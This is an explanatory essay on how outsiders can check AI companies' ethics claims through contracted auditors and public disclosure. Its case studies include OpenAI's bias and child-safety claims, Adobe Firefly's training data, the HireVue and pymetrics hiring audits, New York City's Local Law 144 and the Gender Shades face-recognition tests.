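# Checking AI companies' ethics claims: contracted auditors and public disclosure

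## What an ethics claim is and what it takes to check one

An ethics claim is a public statement by a company that its AI product or its own conduct has an ethical quality such as fairness, privacy, safety or the consent of the people whose data it used. AI companies often make such claims, saying for example that a chatbot is safe for children, that an image generator learned only from licensed pictures, or that hiring software is fair to women. Customers and regulators have to act on these claims, usually without seeing the evidence for them. A claim is externally verifiable if someone outside the company can confirm or refute it using evidence that the company cannot simply choose. This can happen in two main ways. The company can let an outside auditor examine the evidence and report a conclusion, or the evidence can become public so that anyone can test the claim.

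OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a fairness claim in October 2025 when it reported in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any signs of political bias. Its safety claims cover notifying parents when a child appears to be in crisis, safeguards around self-harm and suicide, and "age-appropriate" behaviour, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). On privacy, the software company Adobe tells business customers that it won't train the foundational models of Firefly, its image generator, on their content or data. On training data, Adobe says it trains Firefly only on licensed content, such as its Adobe Stock picture library, and on works whose copyright has expired.

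In April 2024, reporters found that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated images, including some from the rivals it was comparing itself with, and had never made this clear (Bloomberg Government, *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training*, 2024). The Decoder, a technology news site, put the share at 5% of the selected training data and called Adobe "technically correct", since the images came from its own stock library. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who works on copyright and advertising law, thought that Adobe need not say what it trains on as long as it isn't misleading consumers, but that the Midjourney images undermined the idea that Firefly was unique (excerpted in Berkman Klein Center, *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*, 2024). Adobe's claim about its training data was arguably true, but a customer who took it to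 mean that Firefly wasn't trained on Midjourney images was wrong.

### Why using the product doesn't settle it

Buyers can judge a shirt before they buy it and a restaurant after one meal, but some things are hard or impossible for them to judge even after use, because they lack the expertise or because finding out isn't worth the expense. Economists call these credence goods, and much of what matters about AI fits the description. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) points out that customers can usually see price, interface quality and speed, but that reliability and the eventual cost of errors stay partly hidden even after use. Ethical qualities are probably even harder to judge, because a user sees only one set of conversations, and a bias against some group may show only across thousands of them.

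Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, draw a useful distinction within the hidden qualities. Credence attributes are visible from outside, but only as trends over many observations; fairness, privacy protection and safety against rare threats are their examples. Potemkin attributes are invisible from outside altogether, and the main example is how a company made the product: under what labour or ethical standards, with how much testing. ChatGPT's behaviour towards children is a credence attribute in this sense, since testers can hold a thousand conversations and count. Firefly's training set is a Potemkin attribute, because no number of generated pictures would tell a customer everything that went into it. (Adobe's privacy promise belongs there too, although Cihon and colleagues file privacy in general under credence. It is a promise about what Adobe's engineers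 do with files after the files have left the customer's sight.)

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how disclosure affects people's use of AI systems of varying quality. Participants did three different tasks over ten rounds, one of them spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round could delegate the decision to an AI system picked from a pool of ten, some of them low-quality. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. When they saw an accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of each system's data, they avoided low-quality systems much more often, enough to offset a doubling of their number. With both scores visible and low-quality systems common, participants were still too cautious, delegating only about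 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment covered accuracy but not fairness or values, and its participants found out a system's quality after using it, which real buyers of a "fair" or "private" system often don't.

If buyers can't tell a good system from a bad one, a company can make a vague claim at little expense and gain about as much from it as from a true one. Critics call the resulting practice ethics washing, by analogy with polluters' greenwashing. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, quoted in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, defines it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour" by technology companies. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, prefers the term "ethics bluewashing", which covers misleading or unsubstantiated claims and superficial measures that are meant to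 make an organisation look more ethical than it is. He thinks it is tempting because it distracts the public, leaves the organisation's behaviour unchanged, saves money and earns goodwill.

The accusation is hard to check because it concerns motive and a gap between appearance and conduct, and outsiders can't easily see either. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tried to check it by counting words. They searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in 16. In 2024, forms of "ethics" appeared seven times and forms of "safe" 687 times. The article with the most mentions of "ethics" announces a new compliance officer and uses the word only in that person's old job title at Uber. They conclude that OpenAI's public communication uses ethics more for rhetoric than for substance. That may be right, but safety is an ethical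 quality too, and counting either word doesn't show whether the product is safe. Floridi's remedy is more relevant. He calls for public transparency backed by evidence, with metrics that let users compare products and, eventually, certification.

### What makes a claim checkable

That remedy requires claims that evidence could count against. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge using evidence and arguments, and complain that claims about AI are often too vague to assess. Their sample claims vary in how easily they can be checked. If a company says "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", evidence could show that it didn't, but evidence could hardly ever show that a company had broken a promise to act in line with society's interests.

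A slogan becomes testable once it has a named product version, a measure, a threshold, a population and a date. "Our chatbot is safe for children" has none of them. An invented claim that has all five might run:

> In November 2026, testers posing as 13-year-olds asked version 4.2 of our chatbot about dieting, drugs or self-harm in English text conversations of up to ten messages. The chatbot gave a harmful reply in fewer than 1% of these conversations.

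The version and the date matter because companies keep changing their models, so a result from last spring applies only to the version tested then. The measure, "harmful reply", needs written rules for what counts and someone to apply them. The population is the kind of conversation tested, and it is the easiest part of the claim to misrepresent.

Suppose testers hold 300 independent conversations, drawn at random from that population, and see no harmful reply. The true failure rate need not be zero. The usual way to bound it is to ask how high the rate $p$ could be before 300 clean conversations in a row became a 5% fluke:

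$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.0099$$

With no harmful replies in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit is just under 1%, which barely supports the claim. A tester can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut medical researchers use when no patient in a clinical trial has had a side effect. A single harmful reply in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the result would no longer support the claim. Lower rates require far more trials, and a tester would need about 30,000 with no harmful replies to support a figure like OpenAI's 0.01%.

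The arithmetic holds only if the 300 conversations are independent. If they were ten questions, each reworded thirty times, they might be worth closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials only put the limit at about 26%. The graders must also notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before believing a report of zero events. If the graders miss half of the harmful replies, the limit on the true rate doubles to 2%.

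A test result covers only conversations of the kind tested. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer advocacy organisation, tested four AI toys. One of them, a plush bear called Kumma, in some instances discussed sexually explicit topics in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes (The National, 2025). A tester who held 300 two-minute chats with the bear might honestly have reported no failures. Results also varied with the type of conversation in the November 2026 test of ChatGPT behind the Newsroom America headline. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, posed as children and judged 41% of the responses harmful, rising to 82% when it used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. Because the testers chose the prompts, neither figure measures how often ChatGPT harms real children. The group also has a stake in the matter, as its research is helping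 Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Still, a broad promise is much easier to refute than to confirm. A promise to alert parents is broken if most of the alerts don't come, and the center said they failed to come in almost all cases. A month earlier, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had tested a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the group found that some guardrails did not work as intended and rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk". Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that the group advised keeping teenagers off it.

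A claim can be precise without being externally verifiable. OpenAI's political-bias figure has a threshold, a date and a fairly careful measure. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles, and used another of its models to score the answers for five kinds of bias, such as presenting opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. It then applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic to get the 0.01% figure, which outsiders can't check because they don't have that traffic. Sampling general traffic also makes the result look better. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so the sample presumably includes many requests that have nothing to do with politics. The figure is therefore almost no help in judging how ChatGPT handles an argument about immigration, for example. On emotionally charged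 political prompts, OpenAI found moderate bias.

### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, attended by people from universities, AI companies and civil society. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether those organisations followed them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions around them, regardless of the manufacturer's publicity.

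"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" gives three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People whom AI may affect deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say. Users and policymakers can demand more of developers once claims are checkable. And without checks, developers may each cut corners for fear that the others already are. The last reason concerns the companies' own interests, which may be why some of them took part. One question that OpenAI, a co-author, said it hoped to help answer was whether a developer can verify that its competitors follow best practices.

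The ten mechanisms, four institutional, three in software and three in hardware, are:

1. third-party auditing
2. red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws
3. bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety problems
4. sharing information about AI incidents
5. audit trails, meaning records of how a system was built and used
6. interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings
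7. machine-learning methods that protect privacy
8. secure hardware
9. precise measurement of the computing power a project uses
10. computing power for academics, so that they can test industry's claims

On third-party auditing the request was modest. Brundage and colleagues wanted a coalition of interested parties to set up a task force, which would research how to conduct and pay for audits. It would look for suitable first areas to audit, work out how to handle sensitive intellectual property, and balance standard procedures against a technology that keeps changing. They said plainly that established techniques for auditing AI did not yet exist. They saw at least four possible forms: an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, audits wholly within government, audits by private experts, and internal audits followed by publication of some of the results. The bill could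 go to the audited companies, to large firms in the industry or to taxpayers, and they left that open. They did insist that private auditing should complement government regulation and not replace it, and they conceded that some important claims can't be verified at all. (By 2026 there was a proposal for a whole auditing profession.)

In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, throughout their life. It suggests independent certification as one way to do this, but considers compulsory certification of every AI system impractical. It also notes the objection that licensing before release would favour established companies over newcomers.

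### Two routes and what each leaves out

A contracted auditor is an outside body that checks a company under an agreement with it, whether or not the company pays a fee. The agreement sets which products, versions, risks and dates the audit covers. Within those limits, the auditor may be allowed to read internal documents, query unreleased models or inspect training data, and it then tells the public what it concluded. Public disclosure means publishing the evidence for a claim, or the means of testing it, so that anyone can judge the claim.

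Many arrangements fall in between. An auditor may publish a full report after the company has redacted it. A certifier may publish a label and keep the evidence private. OpenAI has published the definitions and some sample prompts from its bias evaluation but kept the traffic data in-house. Advocacy groups run outside tests of chatbots, with no agreement with the company and only the access any customer has. Anyone with an account can check what these groups publish, at least until the company updates the model.

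Auditors can examine information that companies keep secret, but relying on them takes more trust than relying on published evidence. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, and they propose letting auditors examine them. The public then has to believe that the auditor was competent, saw enough and was free to report bad news. Cihon and colleagues add, from research on certification in other industries, that assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork, and should come back regularly. Readers of published evidence can check only what a company chooses to disclose, and Erlei and colleagues note that suppliers have an incentive to reveal what flatters them.

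The confidence a check justifies, which auditors call assurance, therefore depends as much on the kind of claim as on whether the check relies on a contracted auditor or public disclosure. Adobe could settle what Firefly was trained on by publishing the whole dataset, but a company with a library of licensed pictures is unlikely to do that, so an auditor with access to the files is probably the better option. For child safety, people with ordinary accounts could check much of what OpenAI claimed without anyone's permission, but they could not see its internal records of how often its alerts reach the parents of real children.

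## Hiring software: audits that vendors bought and audits that New York City required

Over 90% of US employers screen or rank job applicants by algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). A rejected applicant can't judge whether the software is fair, and an employer can count the results for its own applicants but not for the vendor's other customers. Vendors that claim their software is fair therefore have a reason to hire an outside auditor, and two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, paid for audits in 2020. In 2023, New York City began requiring employers to get such audits and publish the results.

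### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells video interviews and automated assessments to employers. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played psychological games, and algorithms turned the results into scores for eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

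ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the audit as an extended conversation. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and asked stakeholders how the software could fail them. The stakeholders included HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and drew up a list of fixes.

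This did turn up a real problem. HireVue was setting aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they had too little content, and the share differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", explained much of the difference, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human. (Whether a candidate who says "I don't know" does better with the algorithm is another matter, and ORCAA gives no figures on it.)

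ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but also disclosed the audit's limits. It hadn't examined HireVue's custom assessments, which predict things like sales or length of service for a particular employer. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use case, which was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It had also relied on HireVue to say which fixes were complete.

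In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's main conclusion but replaced the first word, "The", with "[HireVue]", so a sentence about the audited assessments seemed to cover all of the company's assessments. The release also mentioned that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written.

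VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers who wanted to compare the two documents had to accept a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page report. Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accepted it and then couldn't quote the report. In an article that Low (2021) reposted, he wrote that he had been forced to agree not to share the document in any way. He could still say that it didn't support the idea that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased, because ORCAA hadn't examined the ones that had drawn the criticism, including those that used facial analysis. (The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had earlier complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition, according to its *In re HireVue*.) HireVue said it had been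 transparent by making the report publicly available, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021).

That answer is hard to accept, because although anyone could read the report, a journalist who noticed the discrepancy couldn't print the two sentences side by side without breaking the agreement. Engler later pointed out in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA worked from HireVue's documents and didn't independently analyse HireVue's data or directly test its models. He thought that under clear professional standards the work might count as a case study or a review rather than an audit. Neither ORCAA's report nor HireVue's press release gives the fee.

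### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Both vendors defined fairness by a test from US employment law. The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the employer, or the software, selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

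Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The software in this example fails the rule, but that doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, describes the rule as "merely a rule of thumb".

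Chance matters too. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and the gap is also statistically significant. The usual check divides the gap between the two rates by the amount they would typically differ by luck. In the example the software passes 81 of 300 applicants overall, or 27%, which gives

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.21}{\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.66$$

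The threshold is 1.96, so an auditor who required both conditions would not report adverse impact here, even with a ratio of 0.70. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, $z$ would be about 2.34 and the auditor would report it. A small employer can therefore have a poor ratio for years without a statistically significant result in any single year.

The ratio also compares only acceptance rates. If software passed 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio would be a comfortable 0.92, even though the software would be rejecting women five times as often as men.

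The ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 in any large pool. ORCAA did check accuracy, but only whether HireVue's models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have got on standard psychometric tests. If the reviewers were poor judges of future employees, a model that accurately predicted their scores would repeat their mistakes.

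Impact ratios mostly leave out disabled applicants. Without data on disability, which employers often don't collect, auditors can't calculate a rate for these applicants. Disabilities also vary so much that a single rate might mean little. A candidate with a speech disorder may do badly in a recorded interview for reasons that impact ratios for race or sex wouldn't reveal. ORCAA heard concerns like this and described making the assessments work for everybody as "an ongoing project".

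Finally, the ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals are repeatedly rejected. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions that pymetrics screened, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

To screen applicants, pymetrics has them play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, the company has about 50 to 100 of the employer's strong performers play the same games, and trains the model to pick out applicants who play like them. Its fairness claim was that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, and retrained or abandoned models that failed. Outsiders could not have confirmed this by playing the games.

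In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University in Boston for an audit led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. Under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments. It could read drafts 30 days before publication, ask for its proprietary information to be removed, and have negative findings accompanied by a description of any repairs it had started. It could not edit the report or otherwise limit its circulation. Wilson promised not to work for a competitor. He published the contract, the budget, his promise and the final report in *Algorithm Audits*. One section of the report is redacted because it describes how pymetrics trains its models.

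The auditors had far more to look at than ORCAA did. According to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), they received pymetrics's source code and eight "notebooks", the working files in which the company's data scientists build a model for a client. One was a blank template. Six came from recent client projects, five of them chosen at random by pymetrics and one because the client had wanted heavy changes to the fairness test. The auditors spent most of their time on the eighth, which came with the full data for its project, including the race and sex of some players. They worked on a computer that pymetrics provided, kept their tests secret from the company, and at the end watched one of its data scientists build and release a model.

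The audit had five questions:

1. Does the code carry out the four-fifths test as the documentation describes?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could corrupt or deliberately biased training data get past the test?
4. Do safeguards stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing an unfair model?
5. Do assumptions made while cleaning the data make the test misleading?

The auditors had also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the categories of race and sex, or the decision to test models after training rather than adjust them during it. They also would not examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. Separately, they did not assess whether the games measure anything relevant to a job because, as computer scientists, they felt unqualified to judge this.

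Within those limits, the company did well. The code carried out the test correctly, and race and sex were not inputs. The auditors tried to introduce bias by manipulating the data on an employer's existing staff, and failed each time. They also found that the software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading an unfair model. The company instead relied on a second data scientist to review a checklist of more than 100 questions, and the auditors considered this safeguard reasonable.

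On the fifth question, the auditors found that when players skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, so this shortcut could have done harm. The model still passed when the auditors filled the gaps in better ways, so they concluded that the shortcut did no harm. They were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its limits.

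Wilson and colleagues worried that taking money would cast doubt on their objectivity, but also that working for free would exploit the graduate students on the team and set a precedent that only well-funded people could follow. They compromised by having pymetrics pay the money as a grant to the university, all of it before the company saw the findings. Even so, four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results. The original plan was a report for the company's clients, and the two sides agreed on a joint paper only after the audit was over.

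These terms are much better than those HireVue's readers got, and Engler praised them. The remaining weakness is that the auditors assumed good faith. They relied on pymetrics to supply representative code and pick the samples honestly, and their main check was the live demonstration. Engler recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, was harsher about both vendors. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), he argued that without common standards such reports are not audits but "a consulting gig". That seems unfair to the pymetrics audit, which tested a definite claim and could have refuted it. A later section uses field experiments to examine how much a vendor's money influences auditors in general.

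### What the software did to real applicants

Unusually, this audit got a follow-up with better data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They too worked under an agreement with pymetrics, and the agreement barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing the research.

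Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which is a clear pass and similar to what researchers at pymetrics had reported. But US guidelines judge discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each position with enough data, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These figures are adjusted for the chance that some positions would fail by luck. Without that adjustment, the share for Black applicants is 17.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

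Pooling data across clients can hide a gap of any size. A vendor might have two clients, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The software selects 50 men and 30 women for the first client, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The impact ratio is 0.60 for women at the first client and 0.60 for men at the second. In the pooled data, the software selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no gap.

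These results don't mean that the Northeastern team made a mistake. They had checked that pymetrics tested each model before release on a reference group of past players, and they warned that they couldn't directly audit whether that group resembled the people who would apply. They hadn't examined the later tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants, which were supposed to catch models that turned out unfair. The audit also concerned the top half and top 30% of scores, while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5, and this difference might account for some of the failures. Still, the audit supported only the claim that pymetrics tested every model before release, not the claim that its models treated applicants fairly.

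Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not reply to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026). Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider requiring that researchers get access.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The vendors chose to have both audits done. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to meet three conditions before they use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. The tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, the results must be public, and candidates must have received notice.

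The law's definition of a tool covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simple output such as a score or a recommendation. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions reached by people or drawn from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters give a software score and a CV equal weight can conclude, without anyone checking in advance, that the law doesn't apply.

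The auditor must be independent. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, has a job with the employer or vendor or a financial interest in either. They don't bar the employer or vendor from paying for the audit, so ORCAA's arrangement with HireVue would probably have qualified.

The calculation is the impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of them. For the employer in the earlier example, the part of the published summary that covers sex might look like this:

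| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |

If the tool scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor instead calculates what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median but almost no women in the top 5%, and an employer might interview only that top 5%.

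Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. Vendors may supply data from many employers for a single audit, and the city's own worked example appears to merge all of it, a practice that hid the disparities at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio for each position instead.

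The employer must post a summary of the results in a conspicuous place in the jobs section of its website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that posted a ratio of 0.30 would comply, although rejected applicants could use that figure as evidence in a suit under ordinary discrimination law. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation up to $1,500 for later ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the fines for prolonged use can be large if the city discovers it.

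### What employers posted

In the first large check, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers as a job seeker might and recorded what each had posted and how easy it was to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues say the evidence doesn't establish that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no such software. Others may have used it and decided, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't "substantially assist" their decisions. Some may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, and some were presumably violating the law. Outsiders can't tell which employers are which, because the law doesn't require an employer that considers itself exempt to say so or give its reasons. The term "null compliance" describes this situation, in which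 a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor a violation.

The same discretion makes the posted results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that the audits in the *Null Compliance* study contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.80. Most hiring software may pass the four-fifths rule, or employers with bad results may have been more inclined to decide that the law didn't cover them. An employer might even be acting legally if it commissions an audit, dislikes the result and then has recruiters give the score slightly less weight. The posted audits don't show how often that happens.

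Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit posted up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city, as far as they could tell, kept no public list. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and estimate that these included only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, replacing the previous one. One report disappeared while the team was still checking its figures.

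Then there were the applicants whose race or sex nobody knew. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and 40 of another 100 people who didn't give their sex. If half of those people were women, and the tool selected 26 of the men among them and 14 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make the difference between passing and failing in the real audits. The gap can be very large. In the pymetrics records, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, even though the company had told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players filled in its demographic survey. (Both figures may be right, since some employers don't let pymetrics ask.)

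Still, New York City's rules forced the release of numbers for dozens of tools, whereas ORCAA published no actual impact ratio for HireVue's software and the Northeastern team showed results for one client's model. With those numbers in a common format, Gerchick and colleagues could build a public dataset and look for patterns across vendors. They recommend a central archive and a standard format for any future law of this kind.

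Groves and colleagues (2024), in a study summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, interviewed auditors, who described trouble getting the data they needed. The auditors also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that bad actors could cherry-pick data or comply in letter only. Groves and colleagues also analysed the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped to shape the definition of a covered tool and to keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits. Eticas, an audit firm, found enough of the work mechanical to automate it with a software tool. But *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), by the firm's founder and lead data scientist, lists the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the problems that other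 cities should fix.

### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has the power to investigate. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. He found it "ineffective", with problems in how the department handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

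The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases were not proven, and the figures don't show how common violations are across the city, but they suggest that the department was missing most of what an auditor could find.

The department relied on complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide for employers. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, only three reached the right place. A better helpline might not have helped much, because applicants have to know that software judged them before they can complain, and the employers breaking the law are the ones that haven't told them. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100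 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Several firms, including DCI and DLA Piper, have since told employers to expect tougher enforcement in 2026. They may be right, but DCI sells bias audits and DLA Piper sells legal advice, so both gain if employers take the warning seriously. In August 2026, two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), still cited the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

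The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. It doesn't change which tools need an audit or who decides. A small amendment could do more for outsiders by requiring employers that use hiring software but consider themselves exempt to say so publicly and give a reason. Where the students found blank pages, a rejected applicant, a reporter or the city would then find a statement they could check.

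## Face recognition: tests by outsiders and a penalty for a false claim

Researchers could study how pymetrics's software had treated millions of applicants only because the company agreed to share its records. But outsiders can test software without the company's agreement if anyone can open an account and use it. By 2017, several companies offered face analysis this way.

### Gender Shades

Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, each had software that took a photo of a face and labelled it male or female. Developers sent it photos through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested all three products in April and May 2017 with only the access that any developer had. (Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so one of the testers had an employer among the tested.)

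The companies had promised very little. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures for existing gender tests and didn't identify the photos used to train the software. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The audit measured something that mattered to buyers and that the companies had left out, but strictly speaking it didn't refute an ethics claim.

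Software could do badly on darker faces and still score well on standard collections of test faces. In two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively many women, and the countries lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Politicians were also convenient because they are public figures and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru divided the six types into a lighter group and a darker group of three each. The annotators labelled sex based on names, titles and appearance,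 using only the two labels that the products offered.

The error rates were:

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
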